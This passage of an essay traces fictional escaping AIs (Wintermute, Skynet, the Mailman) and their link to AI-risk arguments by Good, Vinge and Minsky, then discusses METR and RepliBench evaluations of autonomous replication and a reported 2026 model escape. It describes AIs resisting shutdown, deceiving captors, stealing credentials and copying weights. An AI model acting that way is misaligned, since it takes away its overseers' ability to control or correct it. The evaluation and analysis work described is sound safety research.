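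Treating Wintermute as corporate property explains more of the plot. Blatchford observes that many stories in cyberpunk's best-known anthology are about the young or weak resisting corporate or totalitarian rule. In *Neuromancer*, much of the resistance comes from an AI that a company owns. Being property gives Wintermute a reason to escape. It also gives Wintermute access to a subsidiary that can ship a weapon and to a villa full of systems it can work through, which makes escape much easier than it would be for an AI with no owner.

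### Why the Turing Police fail

The law is meant to catch an AI that improves itself, but Wintermute doesn't rewrite its own code in the novel. It makes telephone calls, orders goods and pays people, as companies do every day. The Flatline says he can't see how anyone would distinguish a move by the company from one its AI makes on its own. He also says the police would wipe a disobedient AI within a nanosecond, but they never wipe Wintermute.

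Wintermute's owners should have been the first to notice. Ashpool's computers wake him to report that the AIs have gone mad, but he is killing himself, partly because 3Jane, with hints from Wintermute, has tampered with the program that keeps him frozen. The rest of the family is frozen or away, and its members have filled the company's systems with so many private schemes and exceptions that the Flatline compares the place to a failing immune system.

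Freeside makes the agents' work harder. When Case asks whether they have jurisdiction there, they answer that their treaties are flexible and that they create more flexibility when they need it. They haven't brought in the resort's security force, perhaps because they don't trust it. Its help might not have saved them, since the drone that attacks them belongs to Freeside's security system.

The agents also mean to put Wintermute on trial. That seems a reasonable way to treat a citizen, even a limited one, but it leaves Wintermute running while they collect witnesses. Human courts lock up dangerous suspects until trial, and the Turing Police could similarly have suspended Wintermute before trying it.

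To work, the scheme would have to monitor what an AI buys, whom it contacts and who works for it. Wintermute was exposed through the patents, apparently not through its program code. Inspectors would need access to the owner's records, and copies of them, on paper or elsewhere, that the AI couldn't alter. The registry would need similar copies of its own files because of what the merged mind does to them.

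Wintermute has the most trouble with the simplest barriers, a lock that isn't connected to anything and a word it can't know. The Tessier-Ashpool family weakened these barriers by losing the key and leaving the word with a bored heiress. An official outside the family could have kept the key and the word, though two officials who didn't know each other would have been safer, because Wintermute is good at finding out what people want.

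Even switching off the mainframe in Berne might not have stopped Wintermute. It tells Case that it is a mistake to confuse it with that machine, and it has been working through the villa's systems for decades. The police would probably have had to cut off Berne, Rio and the villa at the same moment, and the villa is in orbit, on private property, behind a gate that even Wintermute couldn't open.

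## What does Skynet do in the films, and why did it become the standard image?

*The Terminator* reached theaters in October 1984, a few months after *Neuromancer* was published. Gibson spent a whole novel on how an AI gets free of its owners. James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator* and wrote it with Gale Anne Hurd, explained his military computer, Skynet, in a few lines of dialogue and never showed it. Skynet became software spread across the internet only in the third film, which Cameron didn't direct.

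### What the characters say about it

In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains to Sarah Connor why a machine is trying to kill her. The new defense computers were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all", according to the transcript in Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes*, and then they got smart. Skynet saw everyone as a threat, including the people on its own side, and decided on extermination in a microsecond. According to Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*, Cyberdyne Systems had built it for SAC-NORAD, a name that joins NORAD to the command in charge of American bombers and missiles. Reese doesn't mention anybody trying to switch it off. By 2029, survivors led by Sarah's son John have smashed Skynet's defense grid and won. Skynet's last move is to send a Terminator, a robot covered in human flesh, back to 1984 to kill Sarah before she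 has John.

*Terminator 2* (1991) gives dates and a different motive. A Terminator that the resistance has reprogrammed tells Sarah that Cyberdyne will become the military's largest supplier of computers. After stealth bombers fly perfectly without crews, Congress will pass a funding bill, and on August 4, 1997, Skynet will take over all strategic defense decisions from humans. It will learn very fast and become self-aware on August 29. When the people in charge panic and try to shut it down, Skynet will fire its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States.

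In the 1984 film, Skynet decides that people are a threat, and in the 1991 film it has a reason to think so because they have just tried to shut it down. The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn* discusses the 1991 film under the heading "Wrong performance goals", but nobody in the film says what Skynet's goal was. As with Colossus, nearly any goal would give it a reason to resist being shut down.

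Skynet's missile plan is clever because it relies on the Russian military to follow its existing procedures and retaliate. Humans therefore do half of the killing, and Skynet doesn't have to break into any Russian computers.

Skynet doesn't copy itself in either film. "Hooked into everything" describes its connections to other equipment, and like Colossus it acts through weapons its owners gave it. It later builds an army, but the Terminators are weapons, not copies of Skynet. Reese considers the war won once the defense grid is gone, which suggests that no other copy is running elsewhere.

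Skynet becomes a self-spreading program in *Terminator 3* (2003). The Air Force is developing Skynet when a virus starts spreading over the internet and into military computers. The officers give Skynet access to the defense network so that it can destroy the virus, without realizing that Skynet is the virus. John Connor goes looking for Skynet's core to blow it up, but learns that there isn't one, because Skynet is running on ordinary computers all over the world. By 2003 many viewers had the internet at home and had dealt with a virus, so they could easily picture this.

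Like P-1, the new Skynet has copies in too many places for anyone to destroy. P-1 avoided disturbing the computers it ran on, but Skynet starts a nuclear war that must wreck many of its own computers and the power stations that supply them. The earlier Skynet had a better chance of surviving such a war because the military had designed it to fight one.

### The chip that nobody invented

At the end of the first film, Sarah crushes the Terminator in a hydraulic press. Cyberdyne recovers an arm and a damaged processor, and in *Terminator 2* the engineer Miles Dyson is using them to develop a new chip. Skynet will run on chips of this kind and put them in its Terminators, one of which will travel back to 1984 and leave its remains for Cyberdyne to find. Each step follows from the one before, but no one ever works out the design, because Dyson gets it from a Terminator whose own chip is based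 on his work.

The same attack also leads to the birth of John Connor, Skynet's main enemy, because John sends Reese back to protect Sarah and Reese becomes his father. Without the attack, neither Skynet nor John would have existed.

Dyson is a likable man with a family who thinks his chip will do a lot of good. He once asked where the broken processor had come from, and his employers told him not to ask. When Sarah and the Terminator tell him what his work will lead to, he agrees to destroy it, gets them into the laboratory and dies there. He is more sympathetic than Forbin because he never gives a computer control of missiles. Congress and the military do that, and the film shows none of the people who made the decision. They could have bought Dyson's chip and still kept people in charge of the weapons.

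Blowing up a laboratory is therefore an odd way to prevent the war, and the later films more or less show this. In *Terminator 3*, another military developer has obtained Cyberdyne's patents and builds Skynet anyway. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), which ignores the third film, Skynet never exists, but a different military AI called Legion starts much the same war. The studios needed a villain for each sequel, but if the danger keeps returning whoever the inventor is, it must lie in what the military wants to buy.

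### What Ellison's credit is for

Prints of *The Terminator* acknowledge the works of Harlan Ellison, but his complaint about the film did not concern Skynet. It is easy to assume that it did, because Ellison also invented AM, a war computer that exterminates nearly everyone.

Ellison objected to the resemblance between *The Terminator* and "Soldier", an episode of the television series *The Outer Limits* that aired on September 19, 1964. He had loosely adapted it from his 1957 short story "Soldier from Tomorrow". In the episode, an energy weapon hits two infantrymen fighting eighteen hundred years in the future and throws them into a time vortex. One of them, Qarlo, lands in an American city in 1964. *The Terminator* also starts with two fighters from a future war arriving in a present-day American city, but in "Soldier" both sides are human and no computer has taken over.

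Ellison said that the source for *The Terminator* was "Soldier". People often name another of his episodes from the same season, "Demon with a Glass Hand", whose hero comes from the future and has a computer for a hand.

Orion Pictures, the distributor, settled by paying Ellison and adding the credit, which Cameron resented. Because Orion settled, no court decided whether Cameron had copied anything.

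Skynet's origins are also unclear. It resembles Colossus and AM, but a defense computer that turns on its makers was a familiar idea by the 1980s, so Cameron may not have drawn on either. *WarGames* is an unlikely source because Cameron's fourth draft of *Terminator* is dated April 20, 1983, six weeks before *WarGames* opened, though he could have changed Skynet afterward.

### From a film to a figure of speech

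The films drew large audiences. *The Terminator* cost $6.4 million and took in $78 million, and *Terminator 2* took in roughly $520 million. *Colossus* had told a similar story more carefully fourteen years earlier, but its voice and room full of equipment were less memorable than the *Terminator* films' metal skeleton with red eyes.

Only a survey could show what people picture when they hear "artificial intelligence", but the way officials and journalists use the films shows what they expect their audience to recognize. In 2016 General Paul Selva, the second-highest officer in the American military, gave a speech in Washington about what he called the "Terminator Conundrum". Garamone reported the speech in *Vice Chairman* for the Joint Chiefs' website, and Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* illustrated it with a still of the robot army from *Terminator 3*. When Selva discussed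 the subject again that August, Garamone (2016) began another official article by suggesting that the idea behind the films might not be so far-fetched. Popular Science's *Straw Men Are Building Metal Men To Kill You* blames writers and editors for such references and asks whether they really think Cameron has seen the future, though in these cases a general had made the reference first.

Several real systems are also called Skynet, some of them unrelated to the film. Britain launched the first of its Skynet military communications satellites in 1969, fifteen years before *The Terminator*. China's Skynet, a network of surveillance cameras, takes its name from an old Chinese saying about the net of heaven. The NSA used the name for a program that searched Pakistani telephone records for suspected terrorist couriers. The NSA's choice may have been a dark joke, but it could equally be an ordinary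 code name.

The newest use of the name is "Skynet Day", which Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, explain as shorthand for July 22, 2026, when people were absorbing the news that an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment. The model reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The name is an odd choice because the model escaped its makers' confinement and broke into someone else's computers, as P-1 does, while Skynet does neither in the first two films. Skynet is deadly in those films because it has a nuclear arsenal, which the OpenAI model didn't have.

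A familiar story can also make a false report easier to believe. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to tell a London conference that a simulated drone with orders to destroy missile sites had killed its operator for repeatedly interfering, then cut the communications system. Undark recounts that many people, including reporters, took this as fact until Hamilton explained that he had been describing a thought experiment and nobody had run the simulation. In both his story and *Terminator 2*, a machine attacks people because they try to stop it. That similarity may have helped the report spread, although an Air Force officer talking about Air Force drones would have been persuasive anyway.

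### Who decides to launch?

American commanders now mention these films mainly to say that they aren't building anything similar. In November 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command that runs the country's nuclear forces, brought up *WarGames* himself and said that his headquarters did not have a WOPR and never would. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) notes that Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed a few days earlier on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons*, Alex Wellerstein, an expert on nuclear secrecy, said of an earlier Cotton speech that it was safe to assume the military wasn't talking about Skynet, although the plans he was discussing are largely secret.

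Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force made the most definite promise, saying at a conference covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) that the president would always make the decision. That rules out the arrangement in *Terminator 2*. But on the same panel, Major General Ty Neuman described the human's job as making sure the data was right. "A human in the loop" could therefore mean someone who makes the decision or someone who only checks the data, which is a much smaller role.

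Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, accepts that no Pentagon plan looks much like Skynet or WOPR, but he worries about how AI could shape the president's decision. Early-warning systems were designed to give leaders up to 30 minutes to consider an attack by long-range missiles. Some newer missiles could arrive in five, and nobody can be sure beforehand whether they carry nuclear warheads. AI could help by sorting the sensor data, assessing whether the attack is real and drawing up a short list of responses. The president would still choose, but from the AI's list and with hardly any time to question it or the assessment behind it. People under stress also tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment, which Klare calls automation bias.

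The analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed going further. They argued that the United States might need an AI system, with responses chosen in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". This is about as close to Skynet as a serious proposal has come. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center and wanted AI almost everywhere else in the military, rejected the idea outright.

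The Soviet Union built a somewhat similar system called Perimeter, which checked for a nuclear explosion and for silence from Moscow. If it found both, it notified launch officers, who already had permission to retaliate without further orders. Perimeter automated the authorization but left the launch to people. According to Russian media, it still exists and uses some form of AI.

Klare's best-known example of human judgment is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a computer warning of an American missile attack in September 1983, three months after *WarGames* opened, and reported it as a false alarm. Klare says that machines can't have such doubts, which was too strong even in 2020 because a program can report that it isn't sure. Today's language models can also take account of the political situation. His point about training data has held up better. There has never been a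 nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides, so no system can learn from real examples how one begins.

In what Klare calls a "flash war", one country's system misreads a troop movement and recommends precautions. The other country's system mistakes those precautions for preparations to attack, and each round is faster and more alarming than the last. Both systems could be doing exactly what their makers asked, so anyone watching for a hostile, self-aware computer like Skynet would miss the danger. *WarGames*, in which the danger is a false picture on the screens at NORAD, is a better guide to this scenario than *The Terminator*.

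The history that *Terminator 2* gives for Skynet is more useful than Skynet itself. The military hands over its bombers first, and gives up its most important decisions only after the bombers perform perfectly. A government could take the same steps without intending the outcome. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (November 2026), Agahi described American early warning as already partly automated, and the question of adding AI as increasingly relevant because the whole command system is being modernized.

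Writers disagree about whether mentioning Skynet helps. In *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, Hunt uses it to call for laws that would keep humans in nuclear decisions. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complains that the technology industry is so busy with imaginary doomsdays that it has ignored a real one that arose between two nuclear powers.

### Killer robots

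Selva's "Terminator Conundrum" had more to do with the robot than with Skynet. He asked whether anyone should build weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill, and who would do it first. He also used the films to reassure people. At a Georgetown University event reported by C4ISRNET, he distinguished narrow AI, which performs a specific task, from general AI, which he compared to the T-1000, the shape-shifting robot in *Terminator 2*. He said the military wasn't interested in general AI.

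The comparison with Skynet does the most harm in discussions of autonomous weapons. A cheap drone that recognizes a face or a uniform and attacks is narrow AI. It isn't hostile to humanity, but it can still kill the wrong person, or thousands of people if somebody buys enough of them. In 2018 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and three colleagues complained that senior defense officials were dismissing the danger of autonomous weapons because their experts thought "the Skynet thing" unlikely. Russell's side had already tried to replace the Skynet image with their short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down targets chosen by humans.

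Governments also use the films to criticize one another. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defense ministry, warned that unrestricted military use of AI could make the dystopia of *The Terminator* "one day come true". Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* connects the remark to the Pentagon's blacklisting of the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Jiang objected to algorithms deciding who lives and who dies, which is a fair use of the film, though he applied it only to the United States.

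On November 21, 2026, after more than a decade of discussing autonomous weapons, diplomats in Geneva agreed to spend two years working out rules for them. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves the question open. The talks took place under a weapons convention that requires consensus, so any country can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while campaigners accused the governments of putting the problem off again, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

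The delay matters because autonomous weapons don't depend on anything like Skynet. *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (August 2016) cited an estimate that a weapon that could decide what and when to kill was about ten years away. Ten years later, campaigners said armed drones that could strike targets on their own were present in a few conflict zones, though not yet in large numbers.

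## How did the escaped program pass from fiction into argument?

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, provides much of the documented link between these stories and serious warnings about AI. In 1981 he published a novella about a security program that government researchers had left running on a network. Twelve years later, in a paper for a NASA-sponsored conference, he argued that people would not be able to confine machines smarter than themselves, and he cited the novella. But the paper's central argument came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had published it in 1965.

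### The Mailman

*True Names* (Vinge, 1981) describes hackers who call themselves warlocks and meet in a simulated castle under invented names. Anybody who learns a warlock's real name can blackmail him. Federal agents learn that the warlock Mr. Slippery is a novelist named Roger Pollack. They threaten to revoke his license to use a computer, without which he could hardly get a job, unless he helps them identify another member, the Mailman.

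The Mailman communicates with the others only through a teleprinter in the castle. A warlock types a message and gets a reply an hour or a week later, sometimes thousands of words long. The others found this dull at first and left the printouts on the floor, but became interested when the Mailman began to offer wealth and power. Its first recruit, DON.MAC, is supposed to get Venezuela, and a coup takes place there. Erythrina, one of the most skilled warlocks, then watches DON.MAC for two thousand hours and finds only a simulation. She thinks that the Mailman drew him in, learned his real name and killed him.

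These alliances let the Mailman get rid of the people most able to fight it. Venezuela also has enormous, slightly outdated data-processing facilities, which would be valuable to a program short of computing power.

The Mailman has also been altering the programs that the American government uses to apply its laws and distribute its resources. Officials find out only because a few offices of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still keep their main records on paper. In the older departments, where officials can check directly, about 30 percent of the programs show tampering.

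After Erythrina and Pollack destroy the Mailman, she works out what it was. About ten years earlier, an NSA team had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. The team wrote a small program meant to live inside a large system and slowly grow in power and awareness, whatever the system's operators did. The managers canceled the project because it was expensive and because it reminded them of Frankenstein, or at least threatened their power. Somebody left a copy running, and it grew along with the network.

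The replies came late because the Mailman needed hours of processing for a few seconds of consciousness. Erythrina estimates that it was conscious for only fifteen or twenty hours in several years. If that means three years, each second of consciousness took 20 to 30 minutes. Ordinary programs did everything that had to be quick. The teleprinter made the delay look like an affectation, and Erythrina at first suspected an alien in the asteroid belt, half an hour away by radio.

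The Mailman gets loose because its makers lose track of it, much as Burgess loses track of P-1, and not because it breaks out. Erythrina says it was only doing what its designers had built it to do, protecting the system from everyone, including the system's owners. She expects to find more copies of the original program and deal with them one by one.

She has also kept the design for herself. In real life Erythrina is an old woman who has had a stroke, and she is gradually transferring her personality into a modified version of the program so that she can live on after her body dies. Pollack came to see her with a gun because he feared she had become a second Mailman, but he decides to trust her. He may be right about her now, but he can't know what she will be like after centuries as something far more powerful.

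### What Minsky took from it

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition. Most of it is about the human mind. Minsky thought people direct their own thinking through simple symbols, without understanding the machinery underneath, just as the warlocks control a computer network through spells. He also predicted that people would stop writing detailed instructions for computers and instead state what they wanted, leaving other programs to work out how to do it.

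Minsky (1984), in his "Society of Mind" version of the epilogue to *True Names*, lists three dangers of leaving the choice of means to a servant. People may get something they didn't intend, as in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. They may also deceive themselves about what they want. The "ultimate risk" comes when they build programs that pursue goals and make themselves steadily more powerful. He wrote that the slightest accident of careless design would be enough for such programs to put their goals ahead of ours. He expected people to be tempted to build them anyway, partly to avoid the effort of working out what they want.

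His examples all come from fiction. They are the overprotective robots of Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", Colossus, Arthur C. Clarke's HAL and the Mailman. Here a leading AI researcher is clearly using such stories in a serious warning, though as illustrations, and his reasoning would stand without them. He also summarizes them loosely. He says Colossus saves people from an unsuspected enemy, which sounds more like the Martians of the later books than anything in the 1966 novel. He gives the Mailman motives of its own, but Vinge's Mailman carries out its original assignment too thoroughly, which makes it a better example of careless design.

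### Good's machine and Vinge's Singularity

Good had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where he was one of the main users of the codebreaking computer Colossus. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

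Good's argument needs an assumption about how hard each improvement is to make. If every machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the twenty-fifth successor is more than ten times as good as the first machine. But if improvements become harder to find and the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines never get more than about 21 percent better than the first. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his reasoning shows only that it could.

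Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building a superintelligent machine early. Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

Good said he started from research on artificial neural networks, which IBM had asked him to evaluate in 1960. He knew novelists had already written about the subject, since he called his remarks "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". But his argument doesn't involve a program escaping or a computer network.

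Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good at length. Vinge had first written about the idea in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. By the Singularity he meant the arrival of intelligence greater than ours, after which progress would run away and nobody could predict what followed. He expected it within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it might happen:

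1. Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any human being.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman intelligence.
3. People become so closely connected to computers that the combination counts as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

The second route resembles Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which the telephone system comes to life, but Vinge's network includes its users, so a mind of this kind would have nobody to escape from. Vinge thought that computer systems of the time would already have collapsed under their own complexity if administrators couldn't have consulted one another on Usenet, the internet's discussion groups. He thought the internet was progressing faster than any other way of amplifying human intelligence and might bring the Singularity first.

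Vinge had hoped that the routes to superhuman intelligence that involved people would be safer. He ended up unsure, because humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Erythrina, who turns herself into a program in his novella *True Names*, is an example of what worried him, although he wrote her transformation as a happy ending.

Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, that the machine Good described would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. This is a little unfair to Good, because the passage Vinge quotes includes the condition that the machine be docile.

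Vinge was open about his debt to fiction. Nine of the thirty sources he lists are stories or novels, including two of his own, though *Colossus*, *The Adolescence of P-1* and *Neuromancer* are not among them. He cites *True Names* for a possibility he calls far-fetched, that someone could run a human-level mind very slowly on weak hardware. He thought programmers would more likely fail many times before succeeding, and would therefore need hardware considerably more powerful than a brain.

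### Why confinement would fail

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could keep superhuman machines behind physical barriers or restrict them with rules, then examine their results before using them. Vinge answered with a thought experiment. You are locked in your house and can exchange only limited data with your captors, but you think a million times faster than they do, so every minute for them is almost two years for you. Vinge had little doubt that you would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

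Vinge's essay replaces the Mailman, which thinks far more slowly than a human being, with a prisoner who thinks far faster. It also leaves out the Mailman's teleprinter, recruits and coup, so the argument could apply to almost any intelligent machine. HARLIE had already tried the same trick with the G.O.D., but Vinge doesn't mention him, so this is only a resemblance.

The thought experiment is persuasive about the prisoner but includes little about the captors, who could refuse any advice they didn't understand, or ask only for answers that are easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify. Two years of thinking also wouldn't give the prisoner facts that the captors had withheld. Vinge admits that speed isn't enough, since a dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years without having a single human insight.

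His point about competition is harder to answer. He argues that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, if strict enough to be safe, would leave a machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competitors would build the dangerous kind. The same applies to confinement, because people who ignore most of a confined machine's advice gain little from it, and those who listen more will do better, at least for a while.

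Vinge thought that laws against such machines would fail for the same reason. Each advance in automation is so valuable, economically and militarily, that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He treated this as close to inevitable and didn't discuss whether governments could agree on a ban and inspect one another. If they could, the case against confinement would be much weaker, since nobody would have to let a machine out to keep up.

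### An archive and a life form

The machine in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is much more frightening than the Mailman. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, human researchers discover an ancient archive and, by following its instructions, revive a malevolent intelligence that has been dormant for five billion years. It spreads through the galaxy's communications, taking over the systems and minds that receive its messages.

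This adds a way of escaping that the earlier stories lacked. The intelligence isn't running while it is in the archive, so there is nothing to switch off, and it survives for five billion years as a description. In von Neumann's terms, it is a tape without a constructor, which the researchers supply. Anyone guarding against it would have to control who could read the archive.

In *Ghost in the Shell*, Masamune Shirow's manga (1989 to 1991) and Mamoru Oshii's film (1995), a government agency writes a program for espionage and for hacking people's computerized brains. The program becomes self-aware while traveling through networks, and its makers treat this as a fault. When it turns up in an artificial body in a rival agency's custody, it declares itself a life form and asks for political asylum.

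The Puppet Master in *Ghost in the Shell* can copy itself but doesn't think that is enough. Identical copies add no variety and share the same weaknesses, so one virus could destroy them all. It therefore wants to merge with the heroine, Motoko Kusanagi, and have offspring that differ from both of them. Wintermute also ends by merging, but out of a compulsion it can't explain, whereas the Puppet Master has a biological reason. Its objection also applies to P-1, whose twenty thousand copies protect it well against a fire or an axe but much less against a flaw they all share.

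### Who says they read these stories?

Many computer people say that *True Names* influenced them, mostly in their thinking about online life rather than AI. According to Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, many veterans of the internet credit it with shaping their ideas about network policy on privacy, anonymity and multiple identities. Abbate, in *True Risks?*, similarly says that it inspired a generation of computer scientists to think in new ways about life online.

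The clearest statement by an AI-risk author comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), who later became one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing-list message of September 7, 1998, he recalls borrowing *True Names* from a library. On page 47 he read that human history would reach a kind of singularity and pass beyond our understanding. He agreed at once, and his next thought was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

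So a general claim about the future changed his life, and he doesn't mention the Mailman. The message begins with a quotation from the foreword to Vinge's 1987 collection, *True Names and Other Dangers*, so he probably borrowed that book. The sentence may therefore not come from the novella. He described another of his pages from that year, *Singularity Analysis*, as educated guesses about life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity".

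The book didn't make him cautious either. In 1998 he wanted the Singularity to happen and called it "the only sane way to go", though he was no longer sure that superintelligent beings wouldn't take people apart for spare atoms. His views on the danger changed in the early 2000s. One of his readers has wondered whether he would have started worrying years earlier if he had discovered Vinge through *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which features a murderous superintelligence. He may well have known that novel by 1998, because his message calls superintelligent beings "Powers", as Vinge does there. But he doesn't name the novel, and he could have picked up the word from others on the mailing list.

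Max More, a philosopher who promotes using technology to enhance human beings, does name it. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he says he read it in February 1993, a month before Vinge presented his paper. But More is an admirer of Vinge's and not chiefly a writer about AI risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience, has often credited Yudkowsky's work. Some of Vinge's ideas may have reached Bostrom through it, but they would have come as arguments and wouldn't show that he had read Vinge's stories.

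In *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, the economist Noah Smith claims that Vinge's two essays on the Singularity contain practically every idea in today's debates about AI. That gives I. J. Good too little credit. Smith says that John von Neumann was the first to imagine machines rapidly building better machines, but Vinge, who quotes a report of von Neumann's remarks, thought von Neumann meant ordinary technological progress.

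No AI-risk author has made a comparable statement about *Ghost in the Shell*. Its program has much in common with the self-copying AI systems that such authors later described, but the resemblance alone does not show influence.

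## Which of the stories' means of escape did AI-risk writers keep?

Vinge and Minsky warned about machines that nobody could yet build. By 2023 language models could run commands on a computer and browse the web, so researchers could start testing whether one of them could live on other people's machines as P-1 does. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defined what this would take. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, require an AI system to do four things without human help:

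1. Make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime.
2. Use money or other resources to get more computing power.
3. Install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself.
4. Recognize when a strategy is failing and try another.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever has them can run a copy. METR calls the four abilities together "autonomous replication and adaptation". By the end of Ryan's novel, P-1 has nearly all of them, though it mostly steals its computing power instead of buying it. This similarity, like the others in this comparison, is not a documented influence. Anyone who worked out what a program needs to survive on other people's computers would come up with much the same list.

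AI-risk writers have kept the stories' many copies, the secret use of other people's computers and the difficulty of getting every copy back. They have dropped the single central computer. Until recently, they had also dropped the idea of one mind spread over thousands of ordinary machines. They have added money, rented hardware and stolen model weights.

| Question | In the stories | In writing about AI risk |
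|---|---|---|
| How does the system get out? | Its makers lose track of it (P-1, the Mailman) or it gets people to free it (Wintermute). Colossus never leaves. | It may take its own weights, but a person may also steal, leak or publish them. |
| What does it copy? | The whole program and everything it has learned (P-1). Colossus and the early Skynet copy nothing. | The weights, and the software that lets the model act. |
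| Where does it run? | On almost any computer it can reach (P-1, Brunner's tapeworm) or in one place (Colossus, the MCP). | On servers with powerful AI processors, and perhaps soon on cheap household devices. |
| How does it get resources? | It takes spare storage and hides the bills (P-1), or its owners supply everything (Colossus). | It earns or steals money and rents computers, or it breaks into them. |
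| What could stop it? | One switch (Joe), or nothing short of dismantling the network (the tapeworm). | Guarding the weights beforehand. Afterward, finding every copy. |

### Somebody else can open the door

METR's definition doesn't require a system to get its own weights out of its developer's computers. Kinniment and colleagues left this step out because they want a test that stays useful even if somebody has already leaked or stolen the weights. METR (2024), in an example procedure for testing models, adds that a person could steal the weights and instruct the model to do harm. Benford's Sapiro, who loads VIRUS onto a computer himself, is closer to this case than anyone in *Neuromancer*.

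A file of stolen model weights is a lot like the archive in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Both are dormant, but they remain dangerous as long as someone might load them into a suitable computer.

Many developers publish their models' weights, and these open-weight models don't need to escape. A closed model, which runs only on computers its developer controls, still has to get out before it can spread. *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, therefore includes escape. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the system's own weights, getting copies running on new computers, acquiring the money or computing power to run them, and keeping access to those computers while staying out of human control.

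Escaping takes different skills from continuing to run afterward. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 showed that a model could escape, but this is little evidence of whether it could have paid for its own computers to run on.

### From the wrong student to a working copy

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, all of which they considered easier than replicating in the real world. The agents finished only the easiest ones. In one of the hardest, an agent had to trick a particular Harvard student into giving up a password by email. The student had agreed to this, and the staff intercepted the messages. The agent researched a different person with the same name and based the email on that person's interests.

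The agents also refused some tasks. The staff changed each refusal into an agreement and let the agent continue, because they wanted to measure its abilities rather than its inclinations.

METR's 2024 procedure turns results like these into a length of time. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they would take a person, with each level four times as long as the one before. The tester adds up the success rates at all the levels to get *L*, and the score in minutes is 4<sup>*L*</sup>. If a model always succeeds at the lowest level and succeeds 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent of the time at the next four, *L* is 3.34 and the score is about 103 minutes, or 1.7 hours. Tasks at the top level would take a person 64 to 256 hours. One example is finding a weakness in a network and writing a worm that takes the network over.

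METR thought that a model scoring under one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that by mid-2025 the best models could complete more than 40 percent of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour.

*RepliBench* showed a similar rise. The best of the first seven models scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. A task counts as passed if any one of ten attempts works, so a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of its attempts would score about 50 percent. This measure is sensible for a program that can keep trying without anyone noticing, but it overstates how well a program would do with a single chance.

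On 11 of the 20 groups, the best success rate rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in the summer of 2025. Models were good at getting computing power and money in simplified tests but much weaker at setting up copies and keeping them going. The institute tests each ability separately, but a real program would need all of them in a row. A program with a 60 percent chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four about 13 percent of the time.

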